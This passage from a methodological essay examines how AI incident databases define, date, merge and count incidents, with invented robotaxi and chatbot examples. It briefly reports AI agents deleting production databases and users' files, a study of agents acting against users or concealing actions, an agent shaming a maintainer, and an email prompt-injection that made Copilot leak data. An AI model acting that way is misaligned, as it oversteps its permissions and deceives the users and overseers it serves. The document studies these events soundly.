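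The argument for this rule is that people use the database to find things. Someone looking for deepfakes of politicians' families could easily miss the Zelenska video if it were one unnamed example in a record about Russian propaganda, while someone studying propaganda needs a record of the whole operation. The Irish politician's deepfake and the investment-fraud network described earlier also have separate records for this reason. Libraries likewise catalogue both a book of essays and a separate edition of one of the essays. The overlap causes a problem only when someone uses the catalogue to count essays, because the same essay can be counted twice.

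If a database has one record for a whole campaign and separate records for some of its parts, the total counts some harm twice. Suppose a fraud campaign uses 200 fake videos and cheats 5,000 people, and three of the videos also have their own records, with 300 victims between them. The database then has four records for one campaign, and adding up their victims gives 5,300, although only 5,000 people lost money.

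Researchers can avoid counting the same harm twice by counting either whole campaigns or individual events. The AIID's "related incident" links don't help much with this, because editors also use them for events that merely share an actor, a mechanism, a lawsuit or a response. A separate "part of" link would identify records contained in others, while still helping people find related records. Until the database has one, researchers have to read the linked records to tell whether one contains the other.

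### Ten documents about two collisions

In an invented case, cars from one robotaxi company are in collisions in different cities. An editor receives eight articles, a lawsuit and a regulator's notice.

| | Published | Document | Editor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 Nov 2025 | Local paper: a robotaxi hit a cyclist on Mill Street yesterday | Open record A, dated 18 Nov 2025 |
| 2 | 20 Nov 2025 | TV station: a robotaxi hit a pedestrian on Mill Street | Attach to A |
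| 3 | 26 Nov 2025 | National paper: rewrite of the first article | Attach to A |
| 4 | 10 Jan 2026 | Local paper: a robotaxi hit a cyclist on Harbour Road yesterday | Open record B, dated 9 Jan 2026 |
| 5 | 12 Jan 2026 | TV station: the Harbour Road collision | Attach to B |
| 6 | 13 Jan 2026 | Technology site: Harbour Road, with one sentence on Mill Street | Attach to B |
| 7 | 2 Feb 2026 | Magazine feature on both collisions | Attach to A and B |
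| 8 | 15 Mar 2026 | Interview: the Mill Street cyclist broke a hip, not a wrist | Attach to A |
| 9 | 20 Apr 2026 | Lawsuit by the Mill Street cyclist | Attach to A |
| 10 | 6 May 2026 | Regulator's notice of an investigation into both collisions | Attach to A and B |

The TV station calls the victim a "pedestrian", which could suggest a different person. But the street, the hour and the car all match, and the cyclist turns out to have been pushing the bicycle across the road. The editor attaches the report without correcting its text, because a report is evidence and should keep the source's own words.

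For the fourth document, the search turns up record A, which involves the same company, the same kind of car and an injured cyclist. The date, city and victim are different, so the document describes a separate event, and the editor opens record B for it. The event might be a variant of A, but nobody knows yet whether the same fault caused both collisions, so the editor makes the safer choice and links the two records as related incidents.

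The magazine feature and the notice each belong to both records. Record A has seven documents and record B has five, which makes twelve attachments from only ten documents. Adding up the reports attached to each record can therefore count the same source twice.

The editors' sequence gives two incidents, but a careful person could draw the boundaries differently. Someone interested in faulty products might treat the suspected fault as one episode and the two collisions as its consequences. Someone building a searchable database might keep one record for the episode and one for each collision, by analogy with the campaign rule.

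| Boundary rule | Records | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each collision | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One for the episode, dated from the first collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One for each collision and one for the episode | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last row also uses the date of the first collision for the episode. If the editor used the date of the regulator's notice instead, 2025 would have one record and 2026 would have two. So the same ten documents can produce a steady trend, a fall or a doubling, even if no one makes a mistake.

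The first rule is the best of the three for counting harmful events, because a car hit someone twice. The second suits a count of suspected faults, but it relies on the regulator having grouped the collisions correctly. The third is suitable for totals only if the researcher removes the overlap.

### Finding boundary errors in a finished dataset

Readers can't detect these errors from the total alone, but the records offer better clues. If a database has one record for the two collisions, its editors may have followed the episode rule or merged the two by accident.

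A record that wrongly merges separate incidents often contains reports that name different places, systems or deployers, as *Incident 101* does. A long span of dates can be another sign. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collected online posts about misbehaving AI systems, used software to group posts about the same incident. The researchers then read every group of three or more posts, and took a span of more than 60 days as a sign that the software had joined separate incidents through a chain of similar posts.

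Sixty days is a reasonable limit for posts, which tend to appear soon after an event, but it would work badly for news and court documents. The seven documents in record A all concern the same collision and appeared over 168 days. For a database like the AIID, comparing event dates is better than comparing publication dates.

Missed merges have different signs. Two records may share an article, or name the same company, place and date. A title about someone suing, fining or investigating suggests that an editor may have opened a record for a response to an incident, as does an incident date that matches the filing date of a lawsuit. A phrase such as "more than a dozen accidents" is a reason to search for records of the individual accidents. A shared article is weaker evidence of a duplicate than it used to be, because the campaign rule allows one article to support two records, but it is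 still a good reason to read both records.

### Logging corrections

The redirect that AIID editors leave after a merge keeps old citations working, but it includes no explanation of the change. Atherton and McGregor warn against changing the boundary of an incident without leaving a note. Their most detailed instructions concern merges of company and system tags. They tell editors who suspect a bad tag merge to stop, preserve the affected identifiers and ask for help, because improvised new entries can make the damage worse. The same caution makes sense when editors suspect a bad merge of incident records.

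To reproduce a yearly total, readers need a log of changes as well as a redirect. A useful log gives the date of each change, the identifiers before and after it, the reason, and the effect on each year's count. Suppose the editor in the robotaxi case had mistaken the lawsuit for a new incident and opened record C, dated 20 April 2026. The correction could read: "3 July 2026: C merged into A. Lawsuit over the same collision. 2026 total: −1; 2025 total: no change."

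Splitting a record needs the same treatment. If editors gave Rotterdam its own record and dated the harm to 2017, the algorithm's first year of use, the total for that year would rise by one, nine years later. Without it, a researcher comparing snapshots from before and after the split could not tell this correction from a newly discovered event.

The log should also distinguish merges from withdrawals. Editors may withdraw a record when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for instance when a supposed deepfake turns out to be genuine footage. Either change lowers the total by one, but only a withdrawal reduces the number of events the database covers.

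## Counting repeated failures of the same system

Editors can create separate records for two robotaxi collisions, but not for thousands of instances of the same chatbot mistake. Paeth and colleagues call this problem *multiplicity*, and note that even rare false answers can affect thousands of people when an application has millions of monthly users. If a chatbot with 10 million monthly users harms one in 10,000 of them in the same way, it harms 1,000 people a month. An editor who opened ten records a day would need 100 days to enter one month's cases, which would equal more than half of everything the AIID had collected by September 2026.

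There is no agreed way to count repeated failures of the same system. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count the harm that one model does through many separate deployments.

### The variant and its identifier

The AIID handles repeated failures of the same system as variants, a category that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. They defined a variant as an incident that has "the same causative factors" as a known incident, produces "similar harms" and involves "the same intelligent systems".

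McGregor and colleagues give the example of facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors were waiting for a known case of misidentification before opening an incident. If every misidentification came to light, opening a separate incident for each would take an editor's time and create further work to investigate and classify it. Under McGregor and colleagues' proposal, the first misidentification would become an incident and each later one would become a variant of it.

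They also considered the view that the system violates Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination merely by operating. One incident would then cover everyone who passes the cameras, and nobody would need to find a misidentification first. On either view, the total rises by one whether the system misidentifies one person or 10,000.

Grouping the repeats makes it harder to cite a particular event, so McGregor and colleagues proposed a longer identifier, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the authority that issues the number. It would matter once several countries ran their own databases and exchanged records, since each might have an incident 12. For the AI scribe that invented a patient's drug use, the original incident would be AIID:1695 and a second patient's could be AIID:1695.1. Old citations would still work, because a number without a variant number refers to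 the incident that was reported first.

This format would also let readers use the same list to count all recorded events by their complete identifiers, or to leave out repeats by counting each incident number once.

### Whether the total includes variants

The AI Incident Database (AIID) presumably excludes variants from its headline total. According to a notice on its record pages, such as *Incident 516*, the database groups a variant under the first reported incident. A variant therefore gets no record or incident number of its own. But the AIID also defines a variant as a distinct incident, so its "number of incidents" leaves out some things that it calls incidents.

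The AI Incident Database (AIID) doesn't publish how many variants it has recorded. Its *Apps and Summaries* page lists charts of incidents over time, reporting lag, news sources and submitters, and a count of the words in the database's reports, but nothing on variants. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes variants as a way to capture recurring patterns of failure, but without a published count, readers can't see which failures recur most.

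One good reason to keep variants out of the headline figure is that, according to the same notice, they don't need a report from outside the AIID, whereas ordinary incidents do. If variants counted, a few determined users could add hundreds of incidents by submitting their own chatbot conversations.

The looser evidence rule fits what the AIID wanted variants for. In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues wrote that they hoped to assemble large datasets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests. They planned to start with harmful text from generative models. They also expected those models to make the curve of incidents "become vertical", and planned to use variants to cope with the increase. The database had slightly more than 400 incidents at the time and about four times as many by September 2026, which is fast growth but not close to vertical.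 Grouping may have held the number down, but so would the limited number of stories that journalists write about any one fault.

### Testing the three criteria

The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor keeps all three criteria but rewords them slightly. The causes now need only be "substantially similar" rather than the same, and the harms must now be "substantially similar" too. If the system behind either event is unknown, or the mechanism differs substantially, the guide recommends a related-incident link as the safer choice. Editors may also open a new record for a repeat when grouping it with earlier events would obscure distinct actors, places, institutional responses or historical significance.

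The advice on unknown systems is sensible for an editor, but it means that comparing companies by their number of incidents could penalise the more open ones. Two events with a related-incident link have two records, while an incident and its variant share one. A company that explains exactly which system failed, and why, may therefore end up with one record and a list of variants, while a company that explains nothing may get a new record for every failure that reaches the news.

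Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially under one brand name, so a system named in 2022 may not be technically identical to its namesake in 2026. ChatGPT is one example. The AI Incident Database has one record that alleges ChatGPT reinforced a 15-year-old boy's suicidal thinking before his death in Lebanon (1783), and another about ChatGPT conversations that preceded the suicide of a web developer in Montreal (1535). If "system" means the product, the two deaths might involve the same system. If it means the model that wrote the replies, an editor would need to know which version each person used, and a news story may not include that. Either way, separate records are defensible because the people and places differ.

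Failures that recur after an update are harder to classify. Suppose a developer announces that it has fixed a fault, and three months later the same fault harms someone else. An editor who classifies events by product name could file the second one as a variant, but that would hide the most useful fact about it, that the fix failed. It would be better to open a new record, which the guide's exception for distinct institutional responses seems to allow.

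The opposite problem arises when many products use the same model. If 40 companies build customer-service bots on one model and they all give customers the same false refund advice, the AIID's rules could allow anywhere from one record to 40. The AIID's definition of an AI system can include the interface, data, operators and workflow around the model, so an editor could reasonably count the bots as 40 systems. Allmendinger and colleagues used a firmer rule for their own dataset. They merged records of one continuous episode involving the same system and actor, but kept records separate when different actors caused the same harm, which would give 40 records in this example.

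**The same cause.** Reporters usually describe what a system did, and often can't find out why. Paeth and colleagues compare two AIID records about Tesla cars. In record 145, Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. In record 434, a car allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly and caused a pile-up in a tunnel. They note that the causes of such events can differ, but the reports often don't show how. A car that wrongly detects a traffic light might also brake suddenly. If a journalist described only the braking, an editor could easily conclude that both incidents had the same fault.

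The test works better when the cause is public. In Incident 516, a bug in March 2023 exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment information to other users. In Incident 1186, more than 100,000 chatbot conversations became public because search engines had indexed their share links. Both incidents exposed private data and affected ChatGPT users, but the mechanisms were different. The editors gave each its own record, as the current guide would recommend.

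The **similar harms** criterion can split failures caused by a single defect into separate incidents. Suppose the AI scribe invents drug use for two more patients. One spots the error and has to get the file corrected, much like the first patient. The other has surgery, and a doctor who has read the false note withholds a painkiller. The scribe made the same mistake both times, but only the case with the corrected file is clearly a variant of the original incident. The number of records therefore depends partly on what the doctors did with the notes.

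### How computer security counts flaws

In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme counts vulnerabilities rather than attacks, assigning an identifier to each one that is publicly disclosed. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, this lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability. A flaw counts once whether it has been used in a thousand attacks or none. SC Media reports that Log4j, a widely used logging program, has at least six CVE identifiers across its versions. These help a security team check which flaws it has fixed, but they don't show how many attacks took place.

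McGregor and colleagues took their distinction between issues and incidents from CVE, but they handled repeats differently. They assigned each variant to the first known incident and gave the flaw behind both no identifier of its own. The first incident's record therefore describes what happened to somebody and also labels a whole family of failures. If an investigation later finds that the first event had another cause, its variants remain attached to the wrong incident. Giving the flaw a separate identifier and linking every event to it would avoid this.

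The CVE Program also has rules for counting flaws. Under an older set, the *CVE Counting Rules*, the person assigning CVE numbers counts bugs separately if a developer could fix each one independently of the others, even if the vendor releases one patch for all of them.

*The CVE program’s new rules*, by the code-security company Semgrep, quotes 2024 rules for assigning identifiers to flaws that affect several products. Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. Products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality or specification also share one identifier if there is no secure way to use that functionality or specification. If there is a secure way, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier, because its makers could have avoided the problem.

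This last rule works well for AI too, and it gives a principled way to count the failures of the 40 customer-service bots. If no company could have used the model safely for refund advice, there was one failure, in the model. If a simple check against the company's own refund policy would have caught the error, there were 40 failures, one for each company that left out the check. Counting this way also shows who needs to fix something.

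The test of independent fixes works poorly for AI systems. Semgrep considers the definition too vague for real-world use even with ordinary software, where a programmer can often point to the faulty lines. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together. If a chatbot both encourages self-harm and agrees with users' delusions, these might be two defects or two symptoms of a general tendency to please. The developer might find out only by trying to correct one and seeing whether the other changes, and an outsider relying on news reports could not tell. A count of AI flaws will therefore be less exact than a count of CVE identifiers, which is itself imperfect. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* lists common causes of wrong assignments, including poor research into how codebases are related and two authorities numbering flaws without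 talking to each other.

Some AI failures are ordinary software flaws, and the CVE programme can assign them identifiers directly. On its podcast, We Speak CVE, board members discussed how this assignment is technology neutral and extends to AI.

A single total can mislead when it combines flaws with harmful events. A record in *The Agent Incident Registry* can represent an event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. One record covers a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database. Another covers a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to any customer. Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve harm that actually occurred, including just two of the 199 from responsible vulnerability disclosure. The curators label every record, so readers can separate flaws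 from harmful events, but anyone who quotes 487 as the number of "AI agent incidents" is mostly counting records that involve no actual harm.

### One defect with 1,000 victims and another with one

A hypothetical health chatbot has two defects. Defect A leads it to approve a dangerous combination of common medicines, and 1,000 users fall ill over a year. Defect B leads it to ignore an allergy a user mentioned, and one user falls ill. Journalists report on 12 of the cases caused by defect A and on the one caused by defect B.

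| | Defect A | Defect B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (defects) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded incidents, if repeats become variants | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded incidents, if each reported case gets a record | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

Developers can use the number of failures to see how many things need fixing, but they need the number of people harmed to decide what to fix first. Repairing either defect halves the number of failures, but repairing A spares 1,000 people while repairing B spares one.

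The number of recorded incidents measures only how many entries a reader can look up. It approximates the number of known failures if editors group repeats, but otherwise it mostly follows press coverage. Here, 12 of the 13 records exist because journalists kept reporting on defect A, while 988 people who fell ill from the same defect have no record.

The choice matters more in comparisons between years. In the second year the developer repairs defect A. Defect B harms one more person, and four new defects harm five people each. Journalists report one case for each of the five defects.

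| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that caused harm | 2 | 5 |
| New records, if repeats become variants | 2 | 4 |
| New records, if each reported case gets a record | 13 | 5 |
| People harmed | 1,001 | 21 |

The chatbot harmed 98% fewer people, yet the incident count would double in a database that groups repeats. It would fall by more than half in a database that gives each reported case its own record, and both counts would be correct.

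The second row is 4 instead of 5 because the new case of defect B is a variant of a record from the year before. Grouping repeats therefore removes old faults from later years' totals. If the developer didn't fix defect B for a decade and it harmed someone every year, it would add one incident to the first year and none to the other nine. Yearly totals under this rule count newly discovered kinds of failure, so they can fall while well-known failures continue.

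The number of people harmed avoids this problem, but databases rarely record it. The amount of coverage does not indicate the number of victims, since record 1783, about one boy, has six reports, and record 1186, about more than 100,000 conversations, has five. Estimates can also be extremely wide. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 AIID records matching their 2025 question involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Even an exact number of victims would not show how severely each was harmed. A developer with time to repair only one of two defects would also need to know if one caused a day of nausea and the other caused a death.

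## Matching reports by software and merging databases

An editor can search the database for the event in a new article and read the few records that look similar. AIM handles too many news articles for editors to check them this way, and researchers who combine databases must compare thousands of records with thousands of others. Both use software to find duplicates, and its settings affect how many incidents they count.

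### How software compares two texts

The software first turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a common method called TF-IDF, each number stands for one word. The number is higher if the text uses the word often and few other texts contain it, so a street name counts for more than "car". An *embedding* is a vector from a neural network that has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The headlines "Robotaxi hits cyclist" and "Driverless car strikes man on bike" have no words in common, so their TF-IDF similarity is zero, but a good embedding model would give them similar vectors.

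*Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

**cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The top half is the first numbers of the two vectors multiplied together, plus the second numbers multiplied together, and so on. The bottom half is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A similarity of 1 would mean that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Dividing by the lengths allows a short news item to match a long feature.

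Similar texts can be about different events. In the earlier robotaxi example, the local papers' articles on the Mill Street and Harbour Road collisions might differ only in the street, the date and the victim. The first Mill Street article and the later lawsuit are about the same collision, but one describes a crash and the other negligence and damages. A program that relied on text similarity alone could easily count the two collisions as one incident and the lawsuit as another.

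Most systems therefore use similarity only as part of a longer procedure:

1. Find candidate pairs. A set of 10,000 records contains almost 50 million pairs, so the software keeps only those with similar texts, close dates or a shared link.
2. Judge each candidate, using a fixed threshold, a language model or a person.
3. Merge the matches. If A matches B and B matches C, many programs put all three in one group, even if A and C don't match.
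4. Check a sample by hand and count the errors.

Researchers neglect the last step. None of the four systems described below comes with an error rate for its final groups.

### What happens to late articles in AIM

OpenAI's language model o3-mini summarizes each news event that passes AIM's filters, using three articles from different outlets. AIM converts the summary into an embedding and finds the ten existing events with the closest summaries. o3-mini then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, AIM creates a new record.

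Ten candidates should be enough for an unusual event, such as a robot puncturing a can of bear spray in a warehouse. For common events like Tesla crashes and celebrity deepfake scams, the right event might not be among the ten with the closest summaries, and the model would then never compare the right pair. AIM also writes each summary when it adds the record, so the summary may lack later details that would have made a match easier.

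The time limit probably causes more trouble. AIM runs daily on events from one to four days earlier and adds articles to an event for four days, which covers the peak of the news coverage. In principle, the comparison with the ten closest summaries could match later articles to the original event. But the OECD itself warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, which suggests that the comparison often misses them.

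Suppose AIM received a news story about each of the ten documents in the robotaxi case, on the dates given earlier. The first two articles about Mill Street would share a record, and so would the three January articles about Harbour Road. The national newspaper's rewrite came out eight days after the Mill Street collision, so it could get its own record. So could the magazine feature, the interview, the lawsuit and the regulator's notice. In the worst case, AIM would have seven records for two collisions. Because AIM dates records by publication, two would fall in 2025 and five in 2026, although there was one collision in each year.

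Mengesha and colleagues think the window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts, since articles about an incident often appear months or even years later. Few cases remained after they cleaned up AIM's self-harm records, which fits that view, although some of the records they removed were composite narratives. The OECD's description of the method gives no figure for how often the grouping step misses a duplicate or joins different events. OECD staff could estimate how often it misses duplicates by taking a few hundred random records and searching AIM by hand for others about the same event.

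### Why a good ranking can't recognise a new event

The AIID uses software to help its editors match reports to incidents. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes a tool that Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson built as students at Oregon State University. An editor enters the text of a report, and a neural network returns the most similar incidents in the database. The editor then decides whether any of them is the same event.

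*Automating AI Failure Tracking* tests how well different methods match reports to incidents. Its data, from the AIID snapshot of 28 October 2024, covered 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The researchers used 75% of the data to train the models and kept 475 reports for the final test. For each test report, the software ranked the existing incidents by similarity. The table gives the share of test reports for which the correct incident ranked in the top three, five or ten.

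| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 58.4% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Keyword search with generated queries (BM25+T5) | 70.4% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Cross-encoder (quora-roberta-base) | 51.3% | 61.7% | 74.1% |
| Cross-encoder (ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2) | 66.6% | 74.4% | 83.7% |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1) | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Embeddings (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
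| Embeddings (multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1) | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

A cross-encoder reads a report and an incident together and scores the pair, while an embedding model turns each into a vector separately. The best embedding model ranked the right incident in the top three for 98.2% of reports, or 77.2% when given only the title. An editor who uses it can usually read three records instead of searching through 815.

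The right incident came first somewhat less often, for roughly 94% to 95% of reports. That range follows from the 98.2% and the reported mean reciprocal rank of 0.963, an average in which a report scores one point if the right incident comes first, half a point if it comes second and a third of a point if it comes third. A program that always attached a report to the top result would therefore have been wrong about one time in 20.

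Even that figure is probably too favourable for reports about recent events. The incidents had nearly five reports each on average, so the model had probably trained on other articles about many of the incidents in the test. The researchers also trained the model on five progressively larger sets, starting with the oldest reports. Top-three accuracy was 92.1% with the smallest set and 95.3% with the largest, but fell to 88.3% with the third. More data helped overall, though less steadily than the paper suggests.

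The bigger limitation is that every report in the test already belonged to an incident in the database, so the test did not measure whether the software could identify a new event. A ranking always puts some incident first, even when none of the existing incidents matches the report.

Suppose 100 reports arrive, 60 about recorded events and 40 that are each about a different new event. The software ranks the right incident first for 57 of the 60, so its accuracy is 95% on the benchmark, which counts only reports about recorded events. It also ranks some incident first for each of the other 40, perhaps an older crash involving the same model of car. If the software attached every report to its top result, it would add none of the 40 new incidents.

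Setting a minimum similarity score may not separate the two kinds of report. The new crash might score 0.85 against the older one, while a lawsuit scores 0.60 against the crash that led to it. A threshold of 0.7 would then wrongly merge the two crashes and fail to match the lawsuit to its crash. Raising the threshold above 0.85 would separate the crashes but still miss the lawsuit, and lowering it to 0.60 would match the lawsuit but still merge the crashes. An editor can tell the two kinds of report apart by their dates and places, and a language model that reads both texts may be able to as well.

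To test how matching software affects the incident count, researchers could give it each report in order of arrival, along with only the incidents that were in the database that day. The software would have to choose one of those incidents or answer "none". Researchers could then measure its effect on the count, which ranking accuracy can't show, by recording how often it wrongly chose an incident and how often it wrongly answered "none".

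### How chains of similar posts join separate events

*Scheming in the wild* grouped social media posts without an existing list of incidents. After scoring, the researchers considered 895 posts credible evidence of AI systems acting against their users' intentions or concealing what they did. Many of these posts repeated the same stories, so the researchers reduced the set to 698 incidents in three stages.

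First, software compared summaries of the posts using TF-IDF. It started with each post in its own group and repeatedly joined the most similar groups, as long as the average similarity between their posts was at least 0.45. This left 809 groups.

The second stage was meant to combine posts that described the same event in different words. The software looked for groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and deleting data. It merged two groups if their posts spanned no more than 60 days and had an average similarity of at least 0.15. It made 119 merges, which left 690 groups.

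The 60-day limit applied to each pair of groups but not to the chains that merges could create. Suppose Claude deletes three users' files in separate events on 1 January, 15 February and 31 March. The first two events are 45 days apart and the last two 44, so both pairs are within the limit. The software then puts all three events in one group, although the first and last are 89 days apart.

Six posts about Claude deleting data were similarly grouped as one incident, although they described six separate events over 67 days. The deleted data ranged from a mobile app directory to a user's Downloads folder. The third stage, a review of every group with three or more posts, split this group into six incidents and a group of five posts about Replit into five. It also joined two groups about an AI agent that had publicly shamed a software maintainer for rejecting its code. The splits added nine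 incidents and the merger removed one, which brought the total from 690 to 698.

The reviewers split the five Replit posts into too many incidents. According to the appendix, two posts were about the deletion of a production database, two were about a codebase that Replit had wiped, and one was a round-up of destructive actions by several AI agents. That is two incidents and a composite narrative, so the split left the total three too high. The details of the posts were a better guide than their dates. The reviewers split this group partly because its posts spanned 93 days, but they kept together another group that spanned 90 days because all 11 of its posts were about Claude deleting the same home directory.

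The researchers call this stage a manual review in the appendix but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so a language model apparently did at least some of the work. They revised the method several times after spot checks but don't report how many errors the checks found. They did test how well the model's scores agreed with those of human experts on 52 posts, but the scores measured the strength of the evidence, not whether two posts describe the same event.

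The review was also better at finding wrong merges than missed ones. A reviewer reading a group of six posts can see that they describe six different events, but not that a seventh post about one of those events was placed in a group of its own. The researchers acknowledge that the true number could be slightly higher or lower than 698, and they report nothing that shows which is more likely.

Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one story, an agent's deletion of emails. Grouping these correctly accounted for 111 of the 197 duplicates removed. The other 783 posts became 697 incidents. A method can therefore greatly reduce the total by handling one viral story well, even if it does badly on stories that only two or three people shared.

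### Merging three databases

The simplest way to combine databases is to put all their entries in one list. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* did this with 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, for a total of 9,705. Some incidents may appear in more than one database, as the study notes, so 9,705 isn't a count of distinct incidents. The study's purpose was to find out what kinds of response follow an incident. A duplicate doesn't add a new kind, but it can distort how common each kind seems.

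Allmendinger and colleagues merged the same three databases, using data from September 2026, and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. The 1,901 incidents in their study's title are only those for which they could compare company filings from before and after the incident. Quoting that figure as the total would understate it by almost four-fifths.

They first joined records that shared an AIID identifier or a link to the same article. A language model then screened the AIM events that neither of the other databases covered and dropped those without actual harm or without a contribution from an AI system. Next, the software clustered records dated within 45 days of each other with a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.2. The language model then divided each cluster into incidents.

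Human editors had already decided that the records from the AIID and AIAAIC were separate, so the researchers did not let the model merge any two of them while dividing a cluster. Instead, the model compared these records in pairs if their similarity was at least 0.3. If it classified a pair as the same incident, the researchers repeated the comparison twice without giving the model the first result, then used the majority result.

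This procedure is more careful than AIM's because it compares human-edited records one pair at a time and checks each verdict of "same" with a second and third run. These extra runs can cancel a merge but can't add one that the first run missed. The model is also told to keep doubtful records apart. Both make missed merges more likely than wrong ones, so the total is more likely to be too high than too low. Repeated runs don't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time.

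The 45-day window has a similar effect. Allmendinger and colleagues count a later lawsuit as part of the original incident, but in the robotaxi case the lawsuit came 153 days after the Mill Street collision. If the AIID had a record for the collision and AIM had one for the lawsuit, they would normally be in different clusters, so the model would not compare them. A shared article could still connect them in the first step.

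That first step, joining all records that share a link, can merge separate incidents. In the robotaxi case, both collision records link to the magazine feature, so the step would count two collisions as one incident. The published codebook has no exception for articles that cover several events.

Removing duplicates doesn't make the definitions consistent either. The screening for actual harm applied only to records from AIM, so a near miss could enter the merged collection from the AIID but not from AIM. The rule for dating incidents also depends on the source. When the sources don't show when the harm began, a merged incident takes its date from the AIID or AIAAIC if either has a record, and an incident found only in AIM takes the date of a news report. Two events from the same week in December could end up in different years because an AIID editor had noticed only one of them.

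AIM supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents (68%). Trends in the merged total therefore mostly reflect trends in AIM, including the effects of its four-day window and its change of method in November 2024. Researchers who need a more consistent series can also publish the count for each database separately. Recording which incidents appear in several databases is also useful, because the overlap can help estimate how many incidents every database missed.

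The study reports good agreement between its main language model and a human coder on labels such as the type of risk and the company involved, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues report no comparable test of whether the model grouped the records correctly, and none of their robustness checks changes the 45-day window or the similarity thresholds. Their main findings are percentages, which may not change much if some incidents are counted twice, but double counting would inflate the total of 9,001.

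### Measuring errors in matching

Precision and recall can describe a matching program, just as they describe a classifier. Precision is the share of the record pairs the program joined that describe the same event, so wrong merges lower it. Recall is the share of all pairs describing the same event that the program joined, so missed merges lower it.

Suppose a researcher has 160 records of 100 events. Sixty events have two records each and the other 40 have one, so a perfect program would make 60 merges. The actual program makes 55, of which 45 are right. The other ten each wrongly combine the records of two different events that had one record each. Precision is 45 / 55 = 82%, and recall is 45 / 60 = 75%.

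| Result | Events | Records after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Two records correctly merged | 45 | 45 |
| Duplicate remains | 15 | 30 |
| Two different events joined | 20 | 10 |
| Single record correctly left alone | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 105 |

The program returns 105 incidents, which is only 5% too many. Yet 15 duplicates remain and ten events have disappeared into the records of others. Only 65 of the 100 events have exactly one record to themselves. The total looks nearly right because the errors partly cancel:

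**count = true number of events + missed merges − wrong merges**

Here the total is 100 + 15 − 10 = 105. Comparing only this total with a human count would suggest that the program worked well, but someone who used the records to study particular events would soon find errors.

A researcher who knows the program's precision and recall can correct the total without finding the individual errors. The correct number of merges is the number the program made, times precision, divided by recall. Here that is 55 × 0.818 / 0.75 = 60, so the true total is 160 − 60 = 100. In practice the two rates are estimated from a sample, so the corrected total is uncertain.

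The errors may not cancel in the same way every year. Suppose there are again 100 events the following year, but journalists write more about them and each now has two records. With the same recall of 75%, the program makes 75 of the 100 correct merges, and suppose it again makes ten wrong ones. It returns 200 − 85 = 115 incidents. The total has risen by almost 10% because of extra coverage, even though the number of events and the program's recall are unchanged.

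Overall accuracy is a poor measure of matching software because almost all pairs of records describe different events. The 160 records form 12,720 pairs, of which only 60 describe the same event. A program that never merged anything would classify 99.5% of the pairs correctly but overstate the number of events by 60%.

Pair counts can also give too much weight to a viral story. A group of 112 posts needs only 111 merges but contains 6,216 pairs. That one group accounts for 98% of the pairs in the eight viral groups that *Scheming in the wild* lists as correctly merged. A program could merge this group perfectly, miss every pair in the other seven and still have a recall of 98%. When groups vary this much in size, researchers should also report how many events ended up with exactly one record, and the correction above should use the precision and recall of merges instead of pairs.

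A person can estimate precision fairly easily by reading a random sample of the merges. A hundred is enough for a rough estimate. If 82 are right, the true precision is probably between 73% and 88%. Missed merges are much harder to find. If 1,000 duplicate pairs remain among 10,000 records, a person reading random pairs would find one duplicate in about 50,000 pairs. A better method is to choose a few hundred random records and search for duplicates of each, as an AIID editor would. The search should use names, places and court cases as well as the software's similarity score, since it would otherwise miss the same pairs that the software did.

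### Publishing a range of counts

The systems above match reports over different time windows. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, Allmendinger and colleagues look for matches within 45 days, and *Scheming in the wild* allows 60. None of these is the natural length of an incident. A short window leaves lawsuits and follow-up stories as separate incidents, while a long one makes the software more likely to merge distinct events that look similar.

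Similarity thresholds involve the same trade-off, but their values mean little out of context. A threshold of 0.2 that only selects records for a language model to examine isn't necessarily laxer than one of 0.45 that alone determines whether two groups are joined. Scores from TF-IDF and from an embedding model aren't comparable either, so a threshold that worked in one project may be useless in another.

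No setting is obviously right, so researchers should repeat the count with several plausible settings and publish the results. Suppose a researcher runs the same program on two years of records.

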